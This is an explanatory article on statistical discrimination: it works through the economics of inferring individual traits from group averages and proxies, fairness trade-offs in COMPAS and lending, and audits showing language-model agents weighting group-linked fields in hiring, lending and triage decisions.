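# Statistical discrimination by AI agents: how group proxies shape hiring, lending and triage decisions

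## What statistical discrimination is and how an AI agent comes to do it

Statistical discrimination means treating people differently by group because the decision-maker uses group membership to infer something unobserved about them. Economists developed the idea in the early 1970s to explain unequal pay and hiring, but it applies wherever someone decides with incomplete information. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) mentions college admissions, health care and policing alongside employment.

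Suppose a woman applies for a $240,000 mortgage. Her file shows an income of $70,000, two years of steady work, little debt and her address. Her credit history covers one card over fourteen months. The lender wants to know whether she will still be paying in year six, but cannot tell from the file. The loan officer remembers that borrowers from her part of town have fallen behind more often than most, assumes that she is somewhat more likely to do so too, and offers her a higher rate. Another applicant with the same income, job, debts and short credit history lives across the river and gets the ordinary rate. If the two neighborhoods also differ in racial make-up, the officer's guess about repayment leads to different treatment by race. A recruiter does much the same when a résumé has no work sample and the recruiter judges the applicant's ability by the name of the college instead.

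*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tests language models in the role of loan officer. The study uses real US mortgage applications, keeps each applicant's finances fixed, and changes the neighborhood from a majority-White census tract to a majority-minority one. The prompt never states the applicant's race.

Economists call the credit history a signal, meaning an imperfect individual measure of what the lender wants to know. The signal's random error is called noise. Fourteen months of punctual payments, for example, could belong to a careful borrower or a lucky one. A base rate is the share of a group that has a given outcome, so if 60 of every 1,000 borrowers in a neighborhood default, its base rate of default is 6%. The noisier the signal, the more a lender who wants the best guess will rely on the group's base rate.

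### Inference and dislike

In Gary Becker's 1957 model of discrimination, employers dislike hiring Black workers, although Black and white workers are equally productive (Onuchic, 2023, *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*). The model does not depend on missing information. It describes taste-based discrimination, which is treating people differently by group out of preference, whatever the decision-maker believes about their performance.

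The main objection, which the economist Kenneth Arrow pressed, is that such a preference costs money. An employer without it could run a more profitable business and, in a competitive market, eventually displace the others. In later models, however, prejudiced employers can stay in business because finding a job takes time. When some employers refuse Black applicants, those applicants gain less from searching further and will accept lower offers, so even unprejudiced employers can pay them less.

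Arrow's objection does not apply in the same form to statistical discrimination, because the decision-makers in these models maximize profit and have no dislike of anyone. Edmund Phelps (1972) assumed that groups differ, either in average productivity or in how well a test measures it, and showed how employers trying to judge individuals would then treat members of those groups unequally. Arrow (1973) started with groups that are alike and showed how employers' expectations of a difference can produce one.

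A loan officer may reject the same application because of a guess about the applicant's group or because of dislike for it. One way to tell these apart is to give the officer ten years of spotless payment records for both women. A penalty based on inference should then shrink, since the address would add little information, while a penalty based on dislike would not change.

The inference may also be mistaken. The officer may remember a few notorious defaults and overestimate how common defaults are. Statistical discrimination based on false beliefs about groups is called inaccurate statistical discrimination, and it can cost both the lender and the applicant money.

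A language model has no co-workers to avoid or customers to please, so "taste" can only describe a pattern in its decisions in which a group keeps receiving a penalty or bonus no matter how complete the file is.

### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, that law or policy restricts as a basis for decisions. A group proxy is an observable feature, such as a name, neighborhood or college, that correlates with group membership. The address in the mortgage file is a proxy.

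A proxy can carry a group difference into decisions. For example, a lender receives 100 applications from each of two neighborhoods. In the first, 80 applicants are Black and 20 are white; in the second, the numbers are reversed. The lender doesn't see anyone's race and decides only by neighborhood, approving 60% of applicants from the first and 80% from the second. As a result, the lender approves 64 of the 100 Black applicants (48 plus 16) and 76 of the 100 white applicants (12 plus 64).

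It is harder to tell whether the proxy mattered because it signaled race. An address can indicate race, but it can also reflect local layoffs or falling house prices, which bear directly on the loan. Colleges are ambiguous in the same way. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added one line about membership in a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. The line named either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory. The researchers concede that a college also conveys prestige and region. Their best evidence that race played a part is that the bias between the colleges fell significantly when they suppressed the models' internal patterns that encode race, which they had found using separate data.

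This experiment and the mortgage study are both correspondence audits, which submit matched files that differ only in a cue to group membership. Researchers first ran such audits on human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) applies the method to language models by varying identity cues on matched résumés. These audits measure reliance, which is how far a decision changes when only the group proxies in a file change.

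A decision-maker that relies on a group-linked field has not necessarily made a mistake. Wu and Xiao (2026) point out in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* that when changing a field changes a model's decision, the model may be giving that field more weight than its predictive value warrants, less, or about the right amount. Their standard is purely statistical, and they leave it to law and ethics whether a lender should use an informative address at all.

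### Scoring models and agents that read files

Lenders have long used scoring models, which are conventional statistical models fitted to past outcomes to predict one quantity, such as default. A bank might take 50,000 old loans, note which borrowers defaulted, and use a regression to find the weights on income, debt and credit history that best predict those defaults. Each weight is a number an auditor can read. A weight on ZIP code means that ZIP code helped to predict default among those borrowers. If it added nothing beyond income, its weight should be near zero, given enough data. Bad records will still produce a bad model, but an auditor has one place to look for the problem.

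The AI agents that matter most here are systems built on language models that read a case and take or recommend a decision. Such an agent receives the application as text, perhaps with a cover letter and a few lines of instruction, and returns its answer with reasons. Usually nobody has fitted it to data on the lender's past defaults or the employer's past hires. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many organizations use general-purpose models to screen résumés without adapting them to the task. It adds that large collections of résumés with a known correct ranking are hard to obtain, which makes the screening hard to check.

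The agent also weighs the items in a file, but its weights are implicit, so researchers have to infer them from its choices. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, with methods that economists use on human recruiters. They found minimal discrimination against minority groups on average, but the weight given to the same signals of productivity varied with the candidate's combination of demographic characteristics, which an average would hide.

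Wu and Xiao compared the two kinds of system directly. They simulated patients, showed four language models eighty of them with risk scores, and asked which of two further patients should have priority. They also fitted a Bayesian linear regression to the same eighty. Some fields varied with a hidden group label but had no effect on true risk. The researchers then changed one patient's values in those fields to what they would have been in the other group. On average, this did not change the regression's choices, but it changed the language models' probability of choosing that patient by 21 to 29 percentage points. The regression had an advantage because a rule with fixed weights had generated the outcomes, and a scoring model would probably do less well on messy hospital records. Even so, the language models had the same evidence and still gave weight to fields that had no effect on risk.

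Surveys of AI use seldom separate the two kinds of system. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) that 54% of surveyed financial firms were piloting or using AI for credit risk and underwriting, mostly at the pilot or development stage. That figure includes conventional machine learning. But 52% of firms were adopting agentic AI somewhere in the business, and 63% had internal workflows that ran on general-purpose models from outside suppliers.

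In a December 2025 survey by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, 27% of organizations reported using AI in recruiting. Larger employers were more likely to use AI, and 60% of organizations with at least 5,000 employees used it somewhere in human resources. These figures, from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, are unweighted. SHRM (2026) lists résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses.

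### Where an agent's beliefs about groups come from

To speak of an agent's belief about a group is shorthand. It means that the output shifts with a group cue as though the agent held an estimate for that group. The estimate can come from five places:

- the text on which developers first train the model
- post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model follows instructions and norms
- examples in the prompt
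- the agent's memory of its own past decisions
- data that the agent retrieves while it works

Each can be wrong in its own way, and a correction that works on one may leave the others untouched.

Training text mixes census tables and lending research with gossip and old prejudice, and nobody chose the mix with mortgages in mind. A model's associations with a neighborhood therefore largely reflect how people write about it. Those associations may be outdated, exaggerated, or true of the residents but false of the few who apply for a mortgage. A small cue can trigger them. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), researchers replaced an explicit mention of race with the name of a university. Models that saw only the university and a credit score still set substantially different interest rates, and the university name activated the same layers of the network as an explicit mention of race.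 A lender cannot edit the training text, but it can choose another model, withhold the cue, or supply better evidence, though the model may not use that evidence.

Post-training can change these associations a great deal. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one was post-trained. They assessed artificial job candidates whose profiles explicitly stated race, sex and disability. Post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, and it increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Some of this growth occurred because models without post-training barely responded to qualifications, so they were hardly doing the task. Post-training also increased the weights on qualifications,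 by 235 to 352%.

One of their results closely resembles the mortgage file. When a profile lacked work experience, post-training introduced an extra penalty of roughly 5 to 7% for female, Black and disabled candidates alike. A decision-maker who relied on a low opinion of each group when information was missing would penalize them in the same way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether that opinion is accurate.

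Errors from this stage depend on the data the developer used. Wang and colleagues examined the safety portion of the post-training data for Olmo 3, a model family with fully open training data. Text supporting equal standing for disabled people was 34% rarer than similar text about gender and 40% rarer than similar text about race. That fits the pattern in the hiring decisions, though a count of texts in one model family's data cannot establish the cause. If the shortage is the cause, the developer has to fix it, because the employer who rents the model has no access to the data.

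Examples in the prompt are much easier to change. An employer might paste in twenty earlier applications with the decision on each, and the agent then learns from any bias in those decisions. Twenty cases can also contain coincidental patterns. Wu and Xiao's results suggest that adding examples can itself increase a model's reliance on uninformative fields. They gave such fields names related to neighborhood and occupation. With no examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly used them, and its average reliance was −1 percentage point. With eighty examples, reliance rose to about 19 points, and it was still near 16 when the researchers constructed the examples so that each field had exactly zero linear correlation with the outcome. So an operator who replaces biased examples with accurate ones cannot assume that the agent will weight each field correctly.

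An agent with memory can form its own view of a group. Suppose it approves three borrowers from one neighborhood, two of them default, and it stores a note that the area is risky. It then approves fewer people from there and gathers little evidence that could prove the note wrong. Onuchic reviews models in which, for the same reason, employers and short-sighted learning algorithms remain badly informed about the people they avoid. Interaction between agents may add to the problem. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) examines how stereotypes emerge in systems of interacting language models. Erasing the note about the three borrowers removes that error, but the agent could make it again after another unlucky sample.

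Retrieved data can mislead even when every figure is correct. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes résumé-screening systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they fetch documents and add them to the model's prompt. A similar lending agent might look up the default rate for a ZIP code and find a number from 2010, or one that covers all borrowers there when the applicant earns much more than most of them. This is probably the easiest error to trace if the operator logs what the agent fetched, and the remedy is a better source or a narrower search.

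A correspondence audit alone cannot show which of these sources is responsible. Changing the address in the mortgage file may raise the offered rate by half a point in every case. To find the cause, a tester has to repeat the swap while changing one source at a time, for instance by clearing the agent's memory, removing the examples or switching off the search tool. If the half-point increase remains with all three removed, it most likely comes from the model itself, and a lender that has replaced an outdated table of default rates still has the problem.

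## How a group average fills in for missing information

Whether half a point of interest is too much to charge for an address depends on how much the address should count. Economists have a formula for this, which gives the best way to combine a person's record with the average of that person's group. Phelps (1972) introduced the idea in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*.

### Combining a score with an average

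An employer wants to know how well applicants would do a job. Each applicant has a true skill q, measured in points. Within each group, q follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and variance s². The employer cannot see q but sees a test score, which equals q plus noise. The noise averages zero, is unrelated to skill and has variance n². So s describes how much people in the group differ in skill, and n describes how far a typical score lies from the applicant's true skill.

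A score of 60 could come from someone with a skill of 55 who had a lucky day, or someone with a skill of 65 who had an unlucky one. If the group's average is 50, people with a skill of 55 are more common than people with a skill of 65. The lucky day is therefore the likelier explanation, and the best guess is below 60. To find it, the employer looks for the q that makes (q − m)²/s² + (score − q)²/n² as small as possible. This sum grows as q moves away from the group average or from the score, and the solution is:

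estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × m, where w = s² / (s² + n²)

Aigner and Cain (1977) showed in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* that this is an ordinary least-squares regression with a group part and an individual part. The weight w is the test's reliability, meaning the squared correlation between score and true skill. They added that an employer could estimate the regression by measuring how well workers perform after hiring. Usually nobody has done this for a language model, so its implicit weights may not be close to the regression's.

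Now suppose that group A has an average skill of 50, group B has an average of 44, and s is 10 in both. The groups overlap enough that a random person from group B would be more skilled than a random person from group A about one time in three. One applicant from each group scores 60. With n = 10, w is 100/200, or 0.5, and the employer estimates a skill of 55 for the applicant from A and 52 for the applicant from B. With a better test, where n = 5, w rises to 100/125, or 0.8, and the estimates are 58 and 56.8.

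The gap between two people with identical scores has fallen from 3 points to 1.2. It always equals (1 − w) times the difference between the group averages, so with a perfect test it would be zero. As Onuchic notes, a perfectly informative signal leaves no scope for this kind of discrimination. (Both groups have the same n here. Records that are noisier for one group cause a different problem, which comes later.)

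### What the label is worth

An employer who ignores the group makes slightly larger errors. The usual measure of error is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between estimated and true skill. For an employer who uses the group label, it equals (1 − w) × s², which is 50 when n = 10 and 20 when n = 5.

Without the label, and with groups of equal size, the employer sees one pool with an average of 47. Each group's average is 3 points from that, which adds 3², or 9, to the variance of skill and makes it 109. When n = 10, the best linear rule estimates both applicants' skill at 53.8. Its mean squared error is 109 × 100/209, or about 52.2, 4% more than with the label. When n = 5, the error rises from 20 to about 20.3, an increase of less than 2%.

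Averaging four independent tests with n = 10 gives the same precision as one test with n = 5, so the example can also describe thin and thick files. The table assumes the scores on file average 60.

| Tests on file | Weight on the scores (w) | Estimates for A and B | Error with the label | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 and 44 | 100 | 109 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 55 and 52 | 50 | 52.2 |
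| 4 | 0.80 | 58 and 56.8 | 20 | 20.3 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 59.4 and 59.1 | 5.88 | 5.91 |

The group label improves an estimate most when there is no other evidence about the applicant. Each added test measures skill directly, including whatever part of it the group average would have helped to predict, so the label has less left to add. The improvement from the label shrinks roughly with (1 − w)², which is faster than the gap between the two applicants shrinks. For an employer with one test on file, collecting three more would cut the error by 30, compared with about 2 for looking up the group.

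People seem to behave somewhat as the formula predicts. Laouénan and Rathelot (2022), in *Can Information Reduce Ethnic Discrimination?*, studied prices on Airbnb, where guests learn more about a listing as ratings accumulate. Hosts from ethnic minorities charged 3.2% less than other hosts for comparable listings in the same neighborhood. The researchers estimate that this gap would disappear if guests knew everything about a listing's quality.

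The information has to be credible, though. Airbnb research published by the Cato Institute found that reviews by other users can reduce discrimination against guests with African American–sounding names. When guests merely described themselves, hosts still accepted those with white-sounding names 12.8 percentage points more often, about the same gap as with no description. A flattering self-description has a large n in the formula. A long cover letter may likewise add little reliable information about an applicant.

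Extra fields help only if they measure what the group average was standing in for. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) suggests that knowing a patient's DNA and environment might make race irrelevant as a predictor of disease. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) tested more ordinary data in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*. Their model misjudged diabetes risk by race when it used only age and body mass index, but the errors persisted even after they added ten more facts, including family history, waist circumference, income and insurance.

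### How a proxy does the label's work

Suppose the employer knows an applicant's neighborhood but not their group. In one neighborhood, 80% of applicants belong to group A and 20% to group B, and in the other the shares are reversed, so the correlation between neighborhood and group is 0.6. Suppose also that neighborhood is connected to skill only through group.

Average skill is 48.8 in the first neighborhood and 45.2 in the second. This 3.6-point difference is 0.6 times the difference between the groups. With n = 10, two applicants who both score 60, one from each neighborhood, receive estimates of 54.6 and 52.8. This 1.8-point gap is also roughly 0.6 times the gap the group label would produce.

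The proxy adds less accuracy than this suggests. It reduces the error from 52.2 to 51.4, whereas the group label would reduce it to 50. The proxy therefore achieves about 35% of the label's reduction, close to the square of its correlation with the group. It falls short because the neighborhood misclassifies a fifth of applicants. For example, someone from group A who lives in the second neighborhood and scores 60 receives an estimate of 52.8, but an employer who knew the group would have estimated 55.

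Several weak proxies can together be nearly as informative as the group label. If a name, a college and an address jointly had a correlation of 0.95 with the group, they would supply about 90% of the label's predictive value, and removing the label from the file would change little. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that gender information leaks into a model of credit default through other fields. Education affected men's predicted risk more than women's, which suggests leakage but could also happen if education really were related to default differently for men and women.

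### What group information adds to real scoring models

In lending, group information adds very little to overall accuracy. For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) built two models of default from the inputs to a large US online lender's underwriting model, one with race and gender included and one without. The model without them had an AUC of 0.665 and the model with them 0.667, a difference well within the margin of error. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, so random guessing scores 0.5.

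The choice between the models still affected borrowers. The model without group information underestimated Black borrowers' default risk and overestimated women's. Switching to the model with group information would raise Black borrowers' average annual rate by 0.8 percentage points and lower their approval rate by 3 points, while women's approval rate would rise by 1.5 points. Coots and colleagues stress that US fair-lending law would not permit the switch.

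Both results can hold partly because a change that affects a small group has little effect on overall accuracy. If group B made up only 10% of the employer's applicants, dropping the label would raise the error from 50 to 50.8. Yet the estimate for an applicant from B with a score of 60 would go from 52 to 54.8, a bigger change than when the groups were equal in size. The lending data also contained no direct record of race. The lender inferred it from surnames and addresses, and inferred gender from first names, so the true labels might have improved accuracy slightly more.

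According to the formula, the effect should be larger among people with very thin files. In *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) studied credit card applicants in Mexico who had no conventional credit score. The lender was partly owned by a delivery company and could see what applicants had ordered through its app. The best model had an AUC of 0.752. The applicant's type of device, operating system and email provider accounted for 0.044 of that, and the delivery orders for 0.028. Social and economic data on the applicant's census tract, the closest equivalent to the address in the mortgage file, accounted for 0.001. Some of the fields that did help may also be proxies, since a phone's make can indicate its owner's income or age.

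Using gender did not improve overall accuracy in Mexico either. Fitting separate models for men and women gave an AUC of 0.750, slightly below the single model's. But the separate models approved 12.3% of the women whom the single model would have rejected, and the overall default rate stayed at about 10%. Separate models let every field have a different weight for each gender, whereas Phelps's formula with equal noise only shifts the average.

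*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compared five types of machine-learning model with and without race as an input, and described the effect of including it as neutral to minimal for three of them.

Some group differences in medicine are larger. In the diabetes study, about 2% of Asian patients to whom the age-and-weight model assigned a 1% risk actually had diabetes. Guidelines recommend screening above roughly 1.5%, so relying on the model would have meant not screening some patients who should have been screened. Still, including race in the model would not change the screening advice for 84% of Asian patients and 97% of Black patients. If a screening costs $100, including race was worth an average of about $1.50 per person. The people whose advice changed were mostly close to the threshold, where the costs and benefits of screening are nearly equal.

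The same team looked at heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025). Between 95% and 98% of people would receive the same decision with or without race in the model. The researchers counted benefit in units of one correctly treated patient, and including race added at most 17 units per 10,000 people in any racial group. They also considered a shortage in which only the quarter of patients at highest risk could get cholesterol-lowering statins. In that case, including race added about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients, because people who just missed the cutoff would have gained a lot from treatment. These figures assume that the models with race estimate risk correctly.

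Hiring for a single vacancy and deciding whom to treat first in an emergency room also involve scarcity, so the small benefits of group information in ordinary screening don't reliably show how useful it is in these decisions.

### What the formula takes for granted

So far the employer has known the true group averages. If the employer wrongly believes that group B's average is 38, the estimate for the applicant from B falls from 52 to 49 when n = 10, and the gap between the two applicants' estimates doubles to 6. The mean squared error over both groups is then 54.5, higher than the 52.2 an employer would get by ignoring groups and using the correct overall average. Using groups becomes less accurate than ignoring them once the believed average of one group is off by more than about 4 points, which is not much when the true difference between the groups is 6.

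Aigner and Cain thought competition would eliminate such mistakes, much as Arrow argued it would eliminate prejudice. They allowed for an exception if all current and potential employers made the same error. Employers who use the same language model could come close to meeting that condition. On Airbnb, guests' false beliefs persisted, and Laouénan and Rathelot attribute 2.5 percentage points of the 3.2% price gap to those beliefs.

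An employer with better information about an individual relies less on its belief about the group, whether that belief is true or false. With n = 5, the mistaken employer's estimate is only 1.2 points too low. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025) show in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* that better information lowers the average pay of a group that employers overrate if it does not help them assign workers to more suitable tasks. They also find that better information is guaranteed to narrow the pay gap between equally skilled groups only under strict conditions.

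The formula also assumes a fixed population and doesn't require an explanation of why the groups differ. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) defends the use of race in medical prediction on the grounds that statistical association is enough for successful prediction within a population. But an average from last year's applicants may be wrong for this year's, and people may change in response to how employers judge them. With n = 10, an applicant who gains ten points of skill through training can expect the estimate to rise by only five. Fang and Moro describe a model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz (1983) in which workers whose tests are noisier train less for this reason, which creates a real difference in skill between groups.

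Finally, the employer has to predict the right outcome. Suppose that both groups have an average skill of 50 and the test measures it fairly, but supervisors rate group B's work 6 points too low. If an applicant from each group scores 60, a scoring model trained on those ratings will give the group A applicant an estimate of 55 and the group B applicant 49 when n = 10, and 58 and 52 when n = 5. The gap stays at 6 however good the test is, because more evidence about skill doesn't correct the ratings. A penalty that persists with a complete file can therefore come from biased outcome data as well as from dislike.

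An employer who checks accuracy in the usual way, by comparing predictions with the ratings, would miss the problem. With n = 10, adding the group label cuts the mean squared error against the ratings from 59 to 50 but raises the error against true skill from 59 to 68.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) make this objection to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They argue that its accuracy is measured using rearrests, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. A correction for race that seems to make the tool less accurate may therefore improve its predictions of who will commit a crime. The size of any improvement is hard to measure because reliable data on who offends don't exist, only data on who gets arrested.

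## Why an accurate group average can still be unfair

Mistakes fall more heavily on one group than on the other even when the outcome data are sound, the employer knows the true group averages, and every estimate follows Phelps's formula.

### Who bears the errors

Suppose the employer with one test on file (n = 10) hires anyone with an estimated skill of at least 55, and groups A and B average 50 and 44. The estimate is halfway between the applicant's score and the group average, so an applicant from A needs a score of 60 and one from B needs 66. If two applicants both have a true skill of 60, which is good enough for the job, the one from A has a 50% chance of being hired and the one from B has a 27% chance. For applicants with a true skill of 50, who are not good enough, the chances are 16% and 5%.

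*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) describes this as the typical pattern, in which groups with higher average outcomes get more mistaken acceptances and groups with lower averages get more mistaken rejections. Leaving group membership out of the data does not fix it. In the example, an employer who ignores groups would require a score of about 62 from everyone, which would give two equally skilled applicants equal chances. But the employer would still reject 59% of the good-enough applicants from B and 54% of those from A, because more of B's are only just above 55. If the employer used group membership, the figures would be 71% and 46%. The paper recommends collecting more information about applicants instead. The better test, where n = 5, raises the chances for the two applicants with a skill of 60 to 77% and 67%.

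For yes-or-no predictions there is an exact formula, which Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain a dispute about the COMPAS risk tool. It applies equally to a lender who flags some borrowers as likely to default:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the group's base rate of default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged borrowers who default.
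- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the lender fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good borrowers whom the lender flags by mistake.

Suppose a lender flags borrowers it expects to default. In two groups of 1,000 borrowers, 80% of the flags are correct (PPV = 0.8) and the lender misses 20% of defaulters (FNR = 0.2). The first group has 500 defaulters, and the lender flags 400 of them. Those 400 make up 80% of all flags, so the lender also flags 100 of the 500 borrowers who would repay, or 20%. The second group has 300 defaulters, and the lender flags 240 of them, along with 60 of the 700 borrowers who would repay, or 8.6%. A borrower who would repay is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though flags are equally accurate in both.

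In the COMPAS dispute, for example, ProPublica, a news organization, found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both findings. In those records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, as measured by arrests. Even if high-risk scores were equally reliable for both races and COMPAS missed the same share of reoffenders in each, this difference in reoffending rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

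Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, about 30% have the outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
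- Balance for the positive class: people who do have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies however the scores are produced, whether by a loan officer, a language model or a regression. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but do not guarantee it. The simplest way to meet them is to give everybody the same score, which is useless for choosing between people.

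The conflict is narrower for decisions than for scores. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) cites work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showing that calibrated scores and equal error rates are compatible if the data on both groups are good enough. In the lending example, suppose better records let the lender flag only 43 good borrowers in the first group and still catch 400 defaulters. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 8.6% and a false negative rate of 20%. The lender can truthfully report a flagged borrower's risk of default as 90% in the first group and 80% in the second, but a flag no longer means the same risk in both. Good borrowers in the first group also still have a higher average score than those in the second, as the theorem requires.

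Patty and Penn connect the choice between equal error rates and equal reliability to what a person would want at different times. Before applying, a borrower who intends to repay would rather belong to the group with fewer mistaken flags, and equal error rates remove that reason for envy. Equal reliability concerns people who already have their decision. If it holds, knowing a flagged borrower's group would not improve the lender's estimate of the risk.

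Defenders of COMPAS object that a gap in error rates is poor evidence of bias, since it can arise when a tool treats people with the same risk alike. They are right that the gap does not prove anyone judged badly. But 20% of good borrowers in one group are still penalized for defaults by people they resemble, compared with 8.6% in the other.

### What it costs to even out the errors

A court or lender can choose to equalize its decisions anyway. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) studied pretrial release in Broward County data and concluded that the trade-off between fairness and public safety can be large. If a court detains fewer people from a group with a higher measured risk, it will release more people who later get arrested.

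Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think this downside is overstated because they object to using arrests as a measure of crime. They cite survey data in which Black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. To test the effect, they constrained standard prediction models to treat Black and other defendants more equally, then compared the predictions with arrests over the following two years.

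The strictest constraint required the model to label equal shares of both groups low risk. The number of Black people labeled high risk who had no later arrest fell from 63 to 2, but the number labeled low risk who were later arrested rose from 107 to 250, out of 262 arrested in total. Both changes occurred because the model labeled 98% of Black people and 99% of others low risk.

A second constraint, aimed at equal error rates, is more favorable to their case. Among Black people, mistaken high-risk labels fell from 96 to 27, while mistaken low-risk labels rose from 62 to 133. These changes nearly cancel out, so accuracy fell only from 74.6% to 74.2%. Whether the exchange is a good one depends on how the harm of detaining someone needlessly compares with the harm of a crime. The constraint also did not fully equalize the error rates. About 7.5% of Black people with no later arrest were still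 labeled high-risk, compared with 2.7% of other people with no later arrest.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little. They argue that the correction makes society no worse off as long as it is no larger than the racial bias in arrests. The condition is reasonable, but nobody can check it without knowing who committed crimes. They estimate that Black people in the COMPAS data received risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people, and take this as a sign of bias in arrests. A court cannot tell from this estimate how many of the 133 arrested people with low-risk labels had done something serious.

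In a study of mortgages by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, a constraint cut the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals of Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of others rose by 6%. False positives, meaning approvals of people whom lenders had actually turned down, rose by 362%. The data recorded lenders' decisions, not repayment, so it is unclear how many of the new loans would have failed. If many did, both lenders and borrowers would lose money, and some borrowers would lose their homes.

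### Judging a person by a group

A lender whose error rates are equal across groups would still be judging people partly by what others have done. *Differences that make a difference* describes an ambitious young woman whose prospective employer expects women to leave work to raise children. She has no such plan and asks the employer not to judge her by her group. Even if the statistic is correct, she has done nothing to make it true of her.

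Her complaint is hard to turn into a principle. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that every way of judging people involves generalizing. A lender who ignores the address and looks only at fourteen months of card payments still relies on how other people with similar records later behaved. The record usually predicts better than the address, but on Schauer's view that is a difference of degree. If generalizing were wrong in itself, using credit histories and job interviews would be wrong too.

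This rebuts the simplest version of the complaint, but it doesn't make every accurate generalization acceptable, and Schauer doesn't think it does. He accepts that there can be good reason to exclude race even when it has some predictive value, because people tend to give it too much weight. The same worry applies to language models, which gave weight to useless group-linked fields in Wu and Xiao's experiments.

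The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011) offers a more workable reading, in which treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information about them that is reasonably available. A recruiter who judges an applicant by the name of their college and leaves the attached work sample unread fails this test, as does an AI agent that settles on a ranking before it has opened half the file. The test still allows decision-makers to use the group average, which is also relevant information. When an applicant's file contains little information, a lender who checks the neighborhood's default rate may come closer to meeting the test than one who refuses to check it.

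Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, agrees that we can generalize about people and still treat them as individuals, as long as we respect their autonomy, meaning their ability to shape their own lives. A later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, describes this as a duty to take due account of what a person's self-defining choices reveal. The woman in the mortgage example has kept a job for two years and stayed out of debt. If the lender lets her address outweigh those choices, it treats her as a product of her neighborhood.

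On this account, an inference from race need not be disrespectful, and Eidelson argues that respect can sometimes require one. The same choice can mean different things depending on who makes it. Applying to an engineering course where nearly all the students are men may be stronger evidence of determination in a woman than in a man, and an employer who ignores that she is a woman would miss that evidence.

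Phelps's formula already gives weight to a person's own record, which is a problem for Eidelson's account. A lender who follows the formula seems to have taken the record into account, so accurate statistical discrimination would mostly pass Eidelson's test. A defender could answer that taking "due" account of the record means giving it more weight than the best prediction does, because people are entitled to have their own conduct count for extra. This would often reduce accuracy only modestly. In the earlier example with one test on file, ignoring the group label raised the mean squared error by only 4%.

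This account is harder to apply to triage. Self-defining choices have little to do with whether a patient with chest pain will get worse in the next hour, so the hospital may have no such choices to consider. If a hospital wrongs a patient by using an accurate group average, it is probably for some other reason.

### Past injustice

An accurate group average may be unfair because past discrimination helped produce it. Suppose banks refused for decades to lend in an applicant's neighborhood because its residents were Black. Families there built up less wealth, so today a lost job leads more quickly to a missed payment, and the neighborhood's default rate is higher. If a lender therefore charges the applicant an extra half a percentage point of interest on a $240,000 loan, the applicant pays about $1,200 more in the first year because of those earlier refusals.

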